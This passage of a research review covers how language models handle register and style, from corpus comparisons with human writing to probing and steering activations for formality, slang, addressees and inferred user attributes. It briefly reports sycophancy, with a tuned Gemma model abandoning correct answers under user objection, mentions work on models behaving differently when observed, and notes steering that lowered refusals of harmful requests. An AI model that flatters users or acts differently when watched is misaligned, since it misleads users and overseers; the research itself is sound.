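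*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) gives some evidence of this from 600 of the same texts. Abbas used a network that represents a text's style as numbers, and labelled whichever continuation was closer in style to the opening as the human one. If a model kept to the opening's style as well as the author did, this method would be right about half the time. For GPT-4o, it was right for 55% of academic articles, 70% of fiction, 84% of news, 95% of scripts and all 100 podcast transcripts. The larger tuned Llama model gave a similar pattern. The models therefore strayed furthest from the opening's style in the most speech-like texts, although the network was trained on Reddit comments and may miss differences within academic prose. When Abbas asked GPT-4o which continuation of a podcast was human, it chose its own two-thirds of the time.

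Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, scored 16 models on Biber's six English dimensions and on eight dimensions for Czech. They also gave each model the first 500 words of human texts to continue. For each dimension, they averaged the difference between the human and model continuations, then divided it by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts. This correction matters because human texts also change between halves; in English, the second halves scored on average 1.5 points lower on the first dimension, toward the informational end.

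Most models moved English texts toward informational production, explicit reference and non-abstract style. The last two shifts fit the feature counts in Reinhart and colleagues' study, since nominalizations belong to explicit reference and passives to abstract style. Models stayed close to human texts on the narrative dimension. Llama 3.1's base version came closest to human texts overall, with an average shift about as large as the difference between two halves of a human text. The old base model davinci-002 did especially well on explicit reference, where most other models failed.

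A higher score means a larger departure from human writing. The best model in Czech scored about 40, and hardly any model scored above that in English. The totals for the two languages aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech total combines eight dimensions instead of six. The scores also count standard errors, which shrink as a collection grows, so they are better for ranking models on one set of texts than for judging how odd a text would seem to a reader. But some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions in Czech, while no model missed it on all six in English.

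### Describing the situation instead

A 500-word opening gives a model a lot of information about how to continue. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, argue that continuing such an opening mainly tests whether a model can extend a pattern, not whether it has learned what a situation calls for. Their prompts described the situation instead. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, the setting and the topic. For a BBC news story, it gave a one-sentence summary. The other registers were introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions and short stories from an online forum.

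They tested seven tuned models with openly available weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, on 600 texts per register. To compare a model with people, they used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. In simplified form, it is

distance² = similarity(human, human) + similarity(model, model) − 2 × similarity(human, model)

Each term is the average similarity between pairs of texts, where two texts are similar if their 67 standardized rates are close. The distance is zero only if the two sets have the same distribution, so it can detect a model whose averages are right but whose texts are too much alike. Two random sets of 600 human texts from one register rarely had a squared distance above about 0.0025.

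Every model exceeded that limit in every register, generally by a much larger factor in conversation than in wikiHow instructions. In conversation, the models were less involved than real speakers and overused constructions such as "the office to which I wrote". The ranking of the models changed with the register, with Qwen models closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus closest in research papers and instructions. Larger models were not consistently better.

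Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, although it greatly improved the smaller Llama model's stories and news reports. In four of the five registers, the models' texts generally varied less than human ones, but their conversations varied more than real speech.

### Rewriting human drafts

Someone who asks a model to edit a draft has already chosen a register, so the model should largely leave it alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) tested whether models do so, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The students had written for the opinion page of a local newspaper, then revised their drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model.

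When the students revised, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. One student began by saying that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" in technology. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini changed this to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement", which drops the "we" and turns the action into a noun. Opinion columns often use the first person, so these edits moved the essays away from the register the students had chosen.

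Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily had about half as many pronouns as essays by people without access. The participants chose how much to use it, so some of this difference may come from the people rather than the model. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

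The effect seems to depend on the starting register. In scientific writing, which is already impersonal, the features examined in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) separated original from model-revised text with an AUROC of only 0.65. Conjunctions were more typical of the human originals, whereas in the student essays the models added coordinating conjunctions. These opposite changes could still make different kinds of writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the variance of linguistic complexity in online writing fell sharply when ChatGPT came out.

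Researchers disagree about whether models preserve meaning when they rewrite text. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that models made styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Abdulhai and colleagues found large shifts in meaning, and some of their examples are hard to explain as changes in style alone. When asked only to fix grammar, Claude Haiku changed a student's conclusion that America may not be ready for self-driving cars into a claim that it is not ready until they can be introduced efficiently.

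### Register analysis as a prompt

A user might get better results by telling the model more precisely which style to write in. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) prompted a small tuned Llama model to analyze a sample of the target style on Biber's dimensions. ("Steering" in their title means prompting, not changing activations.) The model then condensed its analysis into a list of adjectives and rewrote a different text to fit them. In a second version of the method, the model analyzed how the sample differed from the text it had to rewrite.

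This worked well when the change was mostly along one dimension. After the second version rewrote informal sentences about entertainment, an automatic classifier judged 89% of them to be formal. An earlier method, in which the model described the sample's style without a linguistic framework, reached 55%. The new method also preserved meaning better, scoring 0.55 against 0.28.

Imitating individual Reddit users was much harder. Yang and Carpuat measured how closely each rewrite matched the target on factors derived with Biber's method, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Leaving the text unchanged scored 0.50, and the first version of the register prompt scored 0.53. With a larger Llama model, both scored 0.50. A plain request to imitate the sample scored 0.72 with the smaller model, but partly because the model copied words from the sample. The list of adjectives may limit the register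 prompt's performance. "Informal" and "conversational" indicate a direction on the main dimension but leave out most of what the analysis might have found.

### Why tuned models have a narrower range

In English, the pretraining text is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference from human writing, because Llama's base and tuned versions share it, yet the base versions write much more like people. Nieth and colleagues add that the models closest to people included both Qwen models, which learned partly from synthetic text and from other models, and Apertus, which did not learn from another model's outputs. Scarce training text is a more plausible cause of the poor results in Czech.

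Instruction tuning is the better-supported explanation. Its effect may still come from data, since tuned models learn from example answers and people's ratings, which could favor dense, tidy prose. Reinhart and colleagues point out that companies do not publish enough about tuning to show which part is responsible. Different companies' tuning also seems to produce different habits. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters even though the models were imitating human authors.

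However, the base and tuned models received different prompts, which might explain some of the difference between them. Base models received only the opening of a text, while tuned models also received an instruction to continue it. In Halliday's terms, the instruction changes the tenor from that of an author addressing readers to that of an assistant completing an assignment for a client.

Two results from Milička and colleagues suggest that the system prompt and the sampling method affect a model's style. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to that of newer GPT models than to its own style under a short prompt. They also tested a version of the same model, also tuned, that simply continued text. With ordinary random sampling, it reproduced human style very well, so tuning had not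 made human-like variation impossible, at least for this model. When it always chose the most probable token, it was one of the worst performers.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared older base models with newer tuned ones on opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles. In the older models' output, 35 to 39% of sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, close to the newspaper's own 32 to 33%. In the newer models' output, only 1 to 4% were that short, and both grammar and vocabulary were less varied. But the newer models differed from the older ones in age and training, and were prompted to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences, so this comparison also cannot separate the possible causes.

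Poor descriptions of the situation explain less of the differences from human writing. GPT-4o departed from the register even when given a real 500-word opening, which conveys more about a register than almost any description could. Nieth and colleagues also tried five versions of their conversation prompt, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. However, those versions differed in order, tone and phrasing, not in how much they said about the situation.

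The conversation task is also weak because it compared transcripts of real speech with conversations that the model was asked to write between labeled speakers. A person given that prompt would probably write something like a scene from a play, with fewer false starts and half-finished thoughts than real talk, so conversations that people wrote from the same prompts would be a fairer baseline. To separate the effects of tuning from those of prompting, researchers could give the base and tuned versions of one model the same openings, each with and without the instruction. They would also need to repeat the work on current models, since those in these register studies date from 2025 or earlier.

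### Output and representation

Even a well-controlled comparison of this kind would measure only what models write, not how they represent register. If a tuned model continues a podcast transcript in the style of a report, its activations may not distinguish transcripts from reports, or they may separate the two perfectly while tuning has made the model write polished prose in both cases. The feature counts would be the same under either explanation. A base model's match to human rates would be just as ambiguous, since local associations between words might be enough to produce that match.

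Counts can show whether a model's vocabulary becomes more or less varied when its prompt mentions an observer, but not what the model represents about being observed. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's activations, or steer them, for example toward formality, and see whether the counts change.

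## Register and style in the network's activations

Researchers have looked in models' activations for genre, literary style, slang, formality and a few kinds of audience, with mixed success.

### Genre and literary style

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, tested whether simple classifiers could read a passage's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used two collections of text. For the first, the tuned version of the model wrote texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided these into passages, mostly paragraphs, and labeled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mistakes. The second collection came from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), whose web texts they grouped into eight categories, such as news reports, personal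 blogs and opinion.

They scored the probes by macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that category that are correct with the share of the category's texts that the probe identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The best probes scored 0.98 on the model-written passages and 0.71 on CORE, and probes on deeper layers generally scored higher.

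As a baseline, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Those probes did worse, which shows that training put something useful into the activations. The original probes could still rely on spurious correlations, although the researchers take the comparison as evidence that they don't. A trained network has learned that words like "stir" and "whisk" are similar, and an average over many such words could be enough to recognize a recipe without any representation of genre. The study has no words-only classifier to rule this out. Such a classifier would probably do very well on the model-written passages, since brackets and semicolons identify code. The CORE result is more interesting because people wrote those texts and the categories overlap, but we don't know how close a classifier based on word counts would come to the probes' 0.71.

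In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into excerpts of up to 128 tokens, ran them through a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and kept only the activations at the last token, which might be a comma or part of a word. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, a linear probe distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with more than 90% accuracy. Both texts are novels, so they differ mainly in style.

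A more powerful probe, a small neural network, identified which of 13 books an excerpt came from with 75% accuracy. It confused books by the same author far more often than books by different authors. For Nathaniel Hawthorne the rates were 45.6% and 3.3%, and for Woolf they were 44.8% and 2.1%. Sarfati and colleagues see this as a sign that the activations encode an author's style. But the rates were only 6.6% and 2.1% for Herman Melville, whose two books were *Moby-Dick*, about whaling, and *Pierre*, mostly set on land. If the probe relied mainly on style, it should have confused these two more often, so subject matter probably helped.

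When the researchers shuffled every token in the Eliot and Woolf excerpts, a linear probe still separated the two authors with 97% accuracy. It was 92% accurate when they kept blocks of 32 tokens together. Word order therefore contributes little, and Sarfati and colleagues accept that the signal may come largely from vocabulary. A classifier that counts words might do just as well on the fully shuffled excerpts, but they did not report one.

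Two further tests make topic a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out vocabulary. In one, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote novels in a 19th-century style on the same six themes, and linear probes could still tell the two models' writing apart. However, each model may have used certain words and names more often than the other. In the second test, a probe trained to distinguish Gustave Flaubert from Victor Hugo in French scored 79% on the French texts and 82% on English translations. The probe transferred surprisingly well between languages, but a novel's characters and places also stay the same in translation.

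### The same meaning in two registers

Gourisetty, Mohanty and colleagues studied what stays the same in a model's activations when register changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Semantic Abstraction in Biomedical Texts*, they compared technical sentences with plain-language sentences of the same meaning in four biomedical language models: BioBERT, SciBERT, Clinical-T5 and BioGPT. They measured how similar the activations were and used activation patching, which copies activations from one text's processing into another's to see what changes. They report that the two versions converged on shared representations of meaning in the middle to late layers.

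It would make sense for a model that has to recognize "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as the same event to give them similar activations. The model could still represent their difference in register, because two lists of several thousand activations can be very similar overall yet differ reliably along one direction, which is all a linear probe needs. To find out whether models separate register from meaning, researchers would have to probe for register in the layers where sentences with the same meaning become similar. They would also need to check that these sentences become more similar than unrelated ones, because some layers may make all sentences look alike.

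### One word in two registers

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) dealt with the problem of vocabulary more directly in *A Universal Vibe?* by choosing words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London 300 years ago and slang in "That movie was straight fire." The word is the same in both, so any difference in the activations at that word must come from its context.

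Their current dataset has 8,621 labeled uses of such words: 2,835 in English, 4,527 in Hebrew and 1,259 in Russian. All the sentences come from human sources such as film subtitles, forums and social media. Some already had labels, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the rest. The researchers checked samples of its English and Hebrew labels by hand, and at least 92% of its slang labels were correct.

They then ran the sentences through the tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. At the chosen word, a sparse autoencoder broke the activations into 131,072 features, most of them inactive. Each feature received a score:

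Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

For example, feature 35440 at layer 20 was active on 59.9% of English slang uses and 7.8% of literal ones, so its Δ was 52.1 percentage points. The table gives Δ for this feature and two others, with some of the words each makes more likely in the output.

| Feature | English | Hebrew | Russian | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.5 | dudes, funky, homie |
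| 93521 | 39.7 | 13.0 | 42.0 | emojis, vibes, swag |
| 115163 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 37.9 | stuff, stupid, crazy |

Kialy and colleagues dropped features that were rarely active, then listed the 100 with the highest Δ in each of the three languages. Nine features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20 appeared on all three lists. Most features that responded to slang, such as feature 115163, did so in only one or two languages.

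To test whether chance could produce this overlap, the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and repeated the selection. In the first version of the paper, shuffled labels gave an average overlap of 0.74 features and a maximum of 7. That version gave the real overlap as 9 in one place and 20 in another. The current figures, 9 and 10, are still above the shuffled maximum.

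The permutation test shows that the shared features respond to some difference between the slang and literal uses. It is less certain that this difference is register, because the researchers did not fully control for vocabulary. They pooled all the words in a language before calculating Δ. If "fire" appeared 90 times as slang and 10 times literally, while "sick" appeared 10 times as slang and 90 times literally, a feature that detects only the word "fire" would be active on 90% of the slang uses and 10% of the literal uses. Its Δ would be 80 points, even though it does not distinguish slang from literal uses of the word.

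This matters most where a few words dominate. Five words make up 78.5% of the Hebrew slang and 58% of the Russian. Requiring a feature to appear in all three languages helps because the languages use different words, but all three sets include a word for "fire". Calculating Δ separately for each word and then averaging would fix the remaining problem.

Many of the chosen words, when used as slang, convey strong approval or disapproval as well as informality, and the words that feature 93521 promotes include "awesome" and "coolest". A feature for enthusiasm could therefore pass the same test as a feature for informality. Testing neutral slang, such as casual words for money or food, would help to distinguish the two.

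### Steering toward informal language

Kialy and colleagues tested whether the shared features could make sentences about topics such as coffee or holidays less formal, which a feature that detected only the word "fire" would be unlikely to do. They averaged the features' directions and added the result to Gemma's activations while it completed sentences such as "The coffee from that shop tastes". They used six strengths, from −150 (toward formal) to 100 (toward informal), and 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

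At layer 9, the correlation between steering strength and formality was about −0.63 in English, Hebrew and Russian. A correlation of −1 would mean that formality fell in a perfectly straight line as strength rose. The effect also appeared in German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic, which were not used to choose the features. Correlations in these six languages ranged from −0.33 to −0.51 in the current version of the paper and from −0.35 to −0.75 in the first. At the current values, steering strength accounts for about a tenth to a quarter of the variation in the scores, and the rest comes from other factors, including the different openings and errors in the ratings.

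As a control, the researchers steered with random features at −150, 0 and 150 in English and German, and found almost no effect. The average English score stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 with random features, but fell from 0.615 at one extreme to 0.165 at the other with the shared features. Adding and subtracting the shared features also moved formality in opposite directions, which is good evidence that they can influence it.

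Features outside the small shared core can also steer informality. In another test, the researchers steered English with features that ranked high in both Hebrew and Russian but not in English, and the correlation at layer 20 was −0.72. The shared core is therefore only part of the information about informality that the model can use, and perhaps not an especially important part.

The ratings are a weaker part of the evidence. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 overall, but agreement varied by language, from 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English to 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Each figure is based on 30 completions. The human raters did not always agree with each other either, and their scores correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. Of the six languages used to test transfer, only German had any human ratings.

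Random errors by the judge would normally make the steering effect look smaller, so they can't explain it, but a consistent bias could. About 10% of the completions switched to another language, almost always English, and more often when the steering was toward informality. If the judge treated an English phrase in a Thai sentence as casual, some of the apparent change in register would really be a change of language.

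The judge's instructions also described the bottom of the scale as "very informal, casual, slang, colloquial", so one slang word in an otherwise formal sentence could give a completion a low score. Slang is only part of informal register, which also involves contractions, pronouns, sentence structure and other features. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that steering changed the formality of whole completions. A single formality score can't show whether the grammar changed along with the vocabulary. They also studied only one model, at layers that already had suitable autoencoders.

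### Changing the tone of a fixed event

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) defined formality more broadly in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). GPT-4o wrote each version with a good outcome and again with a bad one, for a total of 3,536 texts. When a restaurant changed a reservation, for example, the formal account of the bad outcome included "unnecessary delays for the patrons", and the casual one included "it ended up making us wait longer".

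In one study, researchers looked for a direction for formality by taking the activations for each formal text and subtracting the average across all four tones for the same event and outcome. They then averaged the results across events. They also removed the part of the direction that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones, so that steering toward formality would not turn bad news into good.

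The researchers then asked a tuned Llama model to describe an event in one tone while steering it toward another. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with the output under no steering, a random direction, a direction for the wrong tone and a direction for the opposite tone. It chose the steered sentence in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). The steered sentence won all 160 comparisons when the prompt asked for casual language and the steering was toward formality, and 158 in the reverse case. The event's outcome remained good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 sentences. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave very similar results.

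GPT-4o wrote the texts used to find the direction, so the direction might reflect only GPT-4o's idea of formality. To check this, Du and colleagues had a person write 20 pairs of formal and casual sentences. The direction ranked 18 pairs correctly, while random directions averaged about 10. The test was small and used only one writer, but it makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's mannerisms explain the whole effect.

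The vector added to steer the model was 50 times as long as the typical size of a single activation. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, this is about 78% of the length of the original activation vector (50 divided by the square root of 4,096). Steering this strong shows that the direction can control formality, but tells us little about how the model normally chooses its tone.

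The study also includes a removal experiment, which tests what can be decoded from the activations rather than what the models use. The researchers subtracted the activations for a bad outcome from those for a good outcome in the same tone. If a formal tone added the same amount to both, the subtraction would cancel it out. It did not cancel completely, so how the models represented good and bad news depended partly on tone and audience. Removing the part associated with tone reduced the measures of this dependence to between 46% and 54% of their original values in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, while removing random parts had almost no effect.

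However, Du and colleagues did this on recorded activations rather than while a model was writing, so their result doesn't show whether the model needs the formality direction. Kialy and colleagues' steering doesn't either, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a model past neutral toward the opposite register.

### Whether people notice the change

Both steering studies depend mostly on judgments by language models. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had people judge steered text, though they studied emotional tone rather than formality. They built directions for six emotions from labeled Reddit comments and used them to steer a Llama 3 model at eight strengths. The 190 participants rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand. The table gives their average ratings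 of the intended emotion.

| Intended emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed the change for five emotions, but steering toward surprise had no useful effect. Stronger steering also made the text harder to understand, and ratings for joy peaked just below the maximum strength.

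An automatic classifier's ratings matched people's for most of the emotions but were less reliable for anger. As steering toward anger increased, people perceived more anger, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Human and automatic ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. An automatic judge can therefore be reliable for one style and poor for another. The good agreement on formality in English and German supports using automatic judges for those languages, but not for Thai or Amharic. Du and colleagues' steered sentences also still need human ratings.

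### Representing an addressee

Du and colleagues also tried steering Llama from writing for specialists to writing for children. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the steered version over a random alternative in 19 of 20 comparisons, although 5 of the 20 steered texts had surface errors. Children and specialists are both possible addressees in Bell's terms, and the experiment did not test whether the model distinguishes addressees from people who are only listening.

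In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) come closer to Bell's theory by studying whether a model represents having an addressee at all. They used sparse autoencoders to compare pairs of prompts with the same content. Some pairs contrasted an instruction to respond to a user with an instruction to continue a text. Others contrasted a first-person opinion with someone else's opinion, or the model's own chat format with an unfamiliar one. For each contrast, the researchers selected the feature whose average activity differed most.

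To check what the features did, they gave Gemma and Llama models conversations with several speakers and asked whom the next speaker was addressing. They then altered the models' weights so that no layer could write along a chosen feature's direction. This usually made both base and tuned models worse at identifying the addressee. The result is direct evidence that the models use these directions, because the experiment changed a working model, whereas the earlier one removed tone only from recorded activations.

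Steering with the features also changed the tuned models' sycophancy, or how readily they agreed with or flattered the user. Without steering, the tuned Gemma model abandoned a correct answer 75% of the time when the user objected. Adding the feature for responding to a user raised this to 85%, and adding the feature for continuing a text lowered it to 74%. Across all the measures, 112 of 120 comparisons in the tuned models showed a significant change in the expected direction, compared with 4 of 64 in the base models, and random features had no such effect.

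Sun and colleagues then trained base models to respond to "John" instead of the usual "user". The larger model abandoned correct answers about as often for five other names (roughly 54% of the time) as for John (roughly 55%). They conclude that it matters whether there is an addressee, but not who the addressee is. This conclusion is too broad, because a different name is only a small change in identity. A model might respond quite differently to a child, an employer or an examiner.

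These features could partly represent conversational register as well as an addressee, because an instruction to respond produces conversation, while an instruction to continue a text may produce a story or an article. Sycophancy is also distinct from register, since a model can agree with everything a user says, whether in a formal letter or a casual chat.

### Biber's dimensions and Bell's audience roles

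Tuned Llama and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion parameters have activation directions that raise or lower judged formality far more than random directions do. At least some of this effect carries over to new events and to languages that researchers did not use to find the directions. Researchers do not yet know whether larger, current models work the same way, or how much these directions contribute when nobody is steering the model.

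No study appears to have tested whether Biber's dimensions have counterparts in activations. Nieth and colleagues, like others who use Biber's method, measured the dimensions only in text. Training a probe to predict the dimension scores would not be very informative, because the scores are calculated from surface features of the text, and a baseline using only those features could recover them perfectly. A better test would predict a reply's scores from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes the reply, and compare the accuracy with that of a prediction from the prompt's words.

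Researchers could test how broad the direction is by steering text toward informality and counting Biber's features in it. If the direction corresponds to his main dimension, all of that dimension's features should shift together, while signs of narrative should change much less. If only slang increases, the direction represents something narrower than register.

Bell's full ranking of audience roles also remains untested inside models. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies his roles to model output, but not to activations. A direct test could use prompts in which the person with the $1,200 debt writes to a friend, and the lender is either a second addressee, copied in, or known to be able to read the message. Under Bell's theory, the lender's influence should shrink in that order. The prompts would need to mention the lender equally often and in similar words. Otherwise, a probe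 could identify the lender's role from the wording alone, which is the same weakness the genre probes have.

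## What models infer about the user from wording

A person reading the casual message "hey so if i owe 1200" might guess that the writer is young and short of money. A language model may make similar guesses, and its internal estimate of who is writing to it is called a user model. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit personalization" for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its answer to that inference. Tailored answers alone don't show that a model has made such an inference, because it could answer casual messages casually without estimating anything about their senders.

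### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters. They found no suitable conversations from real users labeled with age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction gave the imaginary user's gender and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected it. They checked the labels by having GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably.

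Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they ended each conversation with an unfinished reply from the chatbot, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the model responds. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were 94 to 98% accurate and the control probes 91 to 96%.

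They then steered the model by adding a probe's weights to its activations while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward a different user each time, and GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two contrasting users. Random guessing would be right half the time. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right for all 30 questions about age, all 30 about education, 97% of those about socioeconomic status and 93% of those about gender. With the reading probes' weights added at the same strength, it was right 80 to 93% of the time.

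Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after it was steered toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat and let people change them. Nineteen people tried it, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. The reading was wrong about him but matched how the model was treating him. This is only an anecdote, but a probe that had merely learned to detect real women would not be expected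 to match the model's mistakes.

### A classifier that sees only the words

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) trained a surface baseline on the same role-played conversations. Its only inputs were words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, and it used no language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes.

| Attribute | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
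|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the margin of error of the word-counting baseline, and every control probe scores below the baseline. Even in the best layers, the probes only match this baseline, although Chen and colleagues took their probes' higher accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up information from the text.

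Garg proposes judging any probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input allows, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with the ceiling set to 1, the share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. Garg reports 0.27, presumably from unrounded scores. This result is very unstable because the floor is so close to the ceiling. The floor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89, which would give a share of 0.45, to 0.94, which would give zero. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison for these probes.

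Other probes do much better by this measure. Garg examined probes for whether a statement is true. Earlier researchers had trained them on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations. A words-only classifier scored 0.49 on that test, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score.

The words-only classifier scored nearly the same when given only the user's turns, so the cues are in what the imaginary users wrote. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the text. The gender scores don't show this, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations scored 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 from training on GPT-3.5's. Llama may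 just have written men and women who were harder to tell apart. Garg's explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better, since changing the source of the training text lowered accuracy by 5 points for age and 7 for socioeconomic status.

Garg says the probes' accuracies can't establish or rule out a user model, because the instructions told the models to reveal each attribute. Probes that separate tests from real requests have the same problem when the two differ in layout or wording.

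Text by real people is a better test. Chen and colleagues applied their gender probes, without retraining, to Reddit comments by 3,044 people. Averaged over men and women, the reading probe's accuracy was 0.85 and the control probe's was 0.70. *Language Models Model Us* also reports that GPT-3.5, when prompted, could accurately infer demographic information about the people who wrote a set of essays. Nobody seems to have trained a words-only classifier on the role-played conversations and tested it on the Reddit comments. If such a classifier scored well below 0.85, that would be good evidence that the reading probe draws on something the model learned in pretraining.

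### Whether steering answers the objection

Chen and colleagues' steering results are a different kind of evidence from the probes' accuracy scores, because a word counter cannot steer a model. The steering results show that the probes' directions can change answers in the expected way, but not that the directions represent the user. Adding a direction for old age might make a model mention pensions and gentle exercise by making the topic more prominent, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. The test questions were requests for advice that could suit different users, so both explanations predict the same answers. Steering success also doesn't support the accuracy scores, because it is a poor guide to how well a probe identifies attributes. The control probes were better than the reading probes at steering but worse at identifying attributes.

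Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, defined a language model's user model by the answers it gives to questions about the user. They gave three language models real chatbot conversations and a set of adversarial prompts, then asked multiple-choice questions about each user's gender, continent, income and ten other attributes. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers and writes these into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. They trained the add-on to make the copy give the same answers about the user as the original.

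When Holmov and colleagues used these 128 numbers to steer a Llama model, its answer about the chosen attribute changed 78% of the time. A direction taken from the original activations changed it 21% of the time, and a random direction 13%. The advantage over the original activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. Steering also changed 37% of Llama's answers about attributes it was not meant to affect.

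The add-on was trained to reproduce answers to these same questions, so its success in changing them partly reflects that training. Its effects on other tasks are more informative. In individual examples, steering changed a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story. Steering the Llama model's estimate of the user's intent toward harmless made it refuse fewer harmful requests, while steering its estimate of gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

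Removing a signal tests more directly whether a model normally uses it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. The more an internal signal changed, the more the model's recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than prompting the model to ignore demographics.

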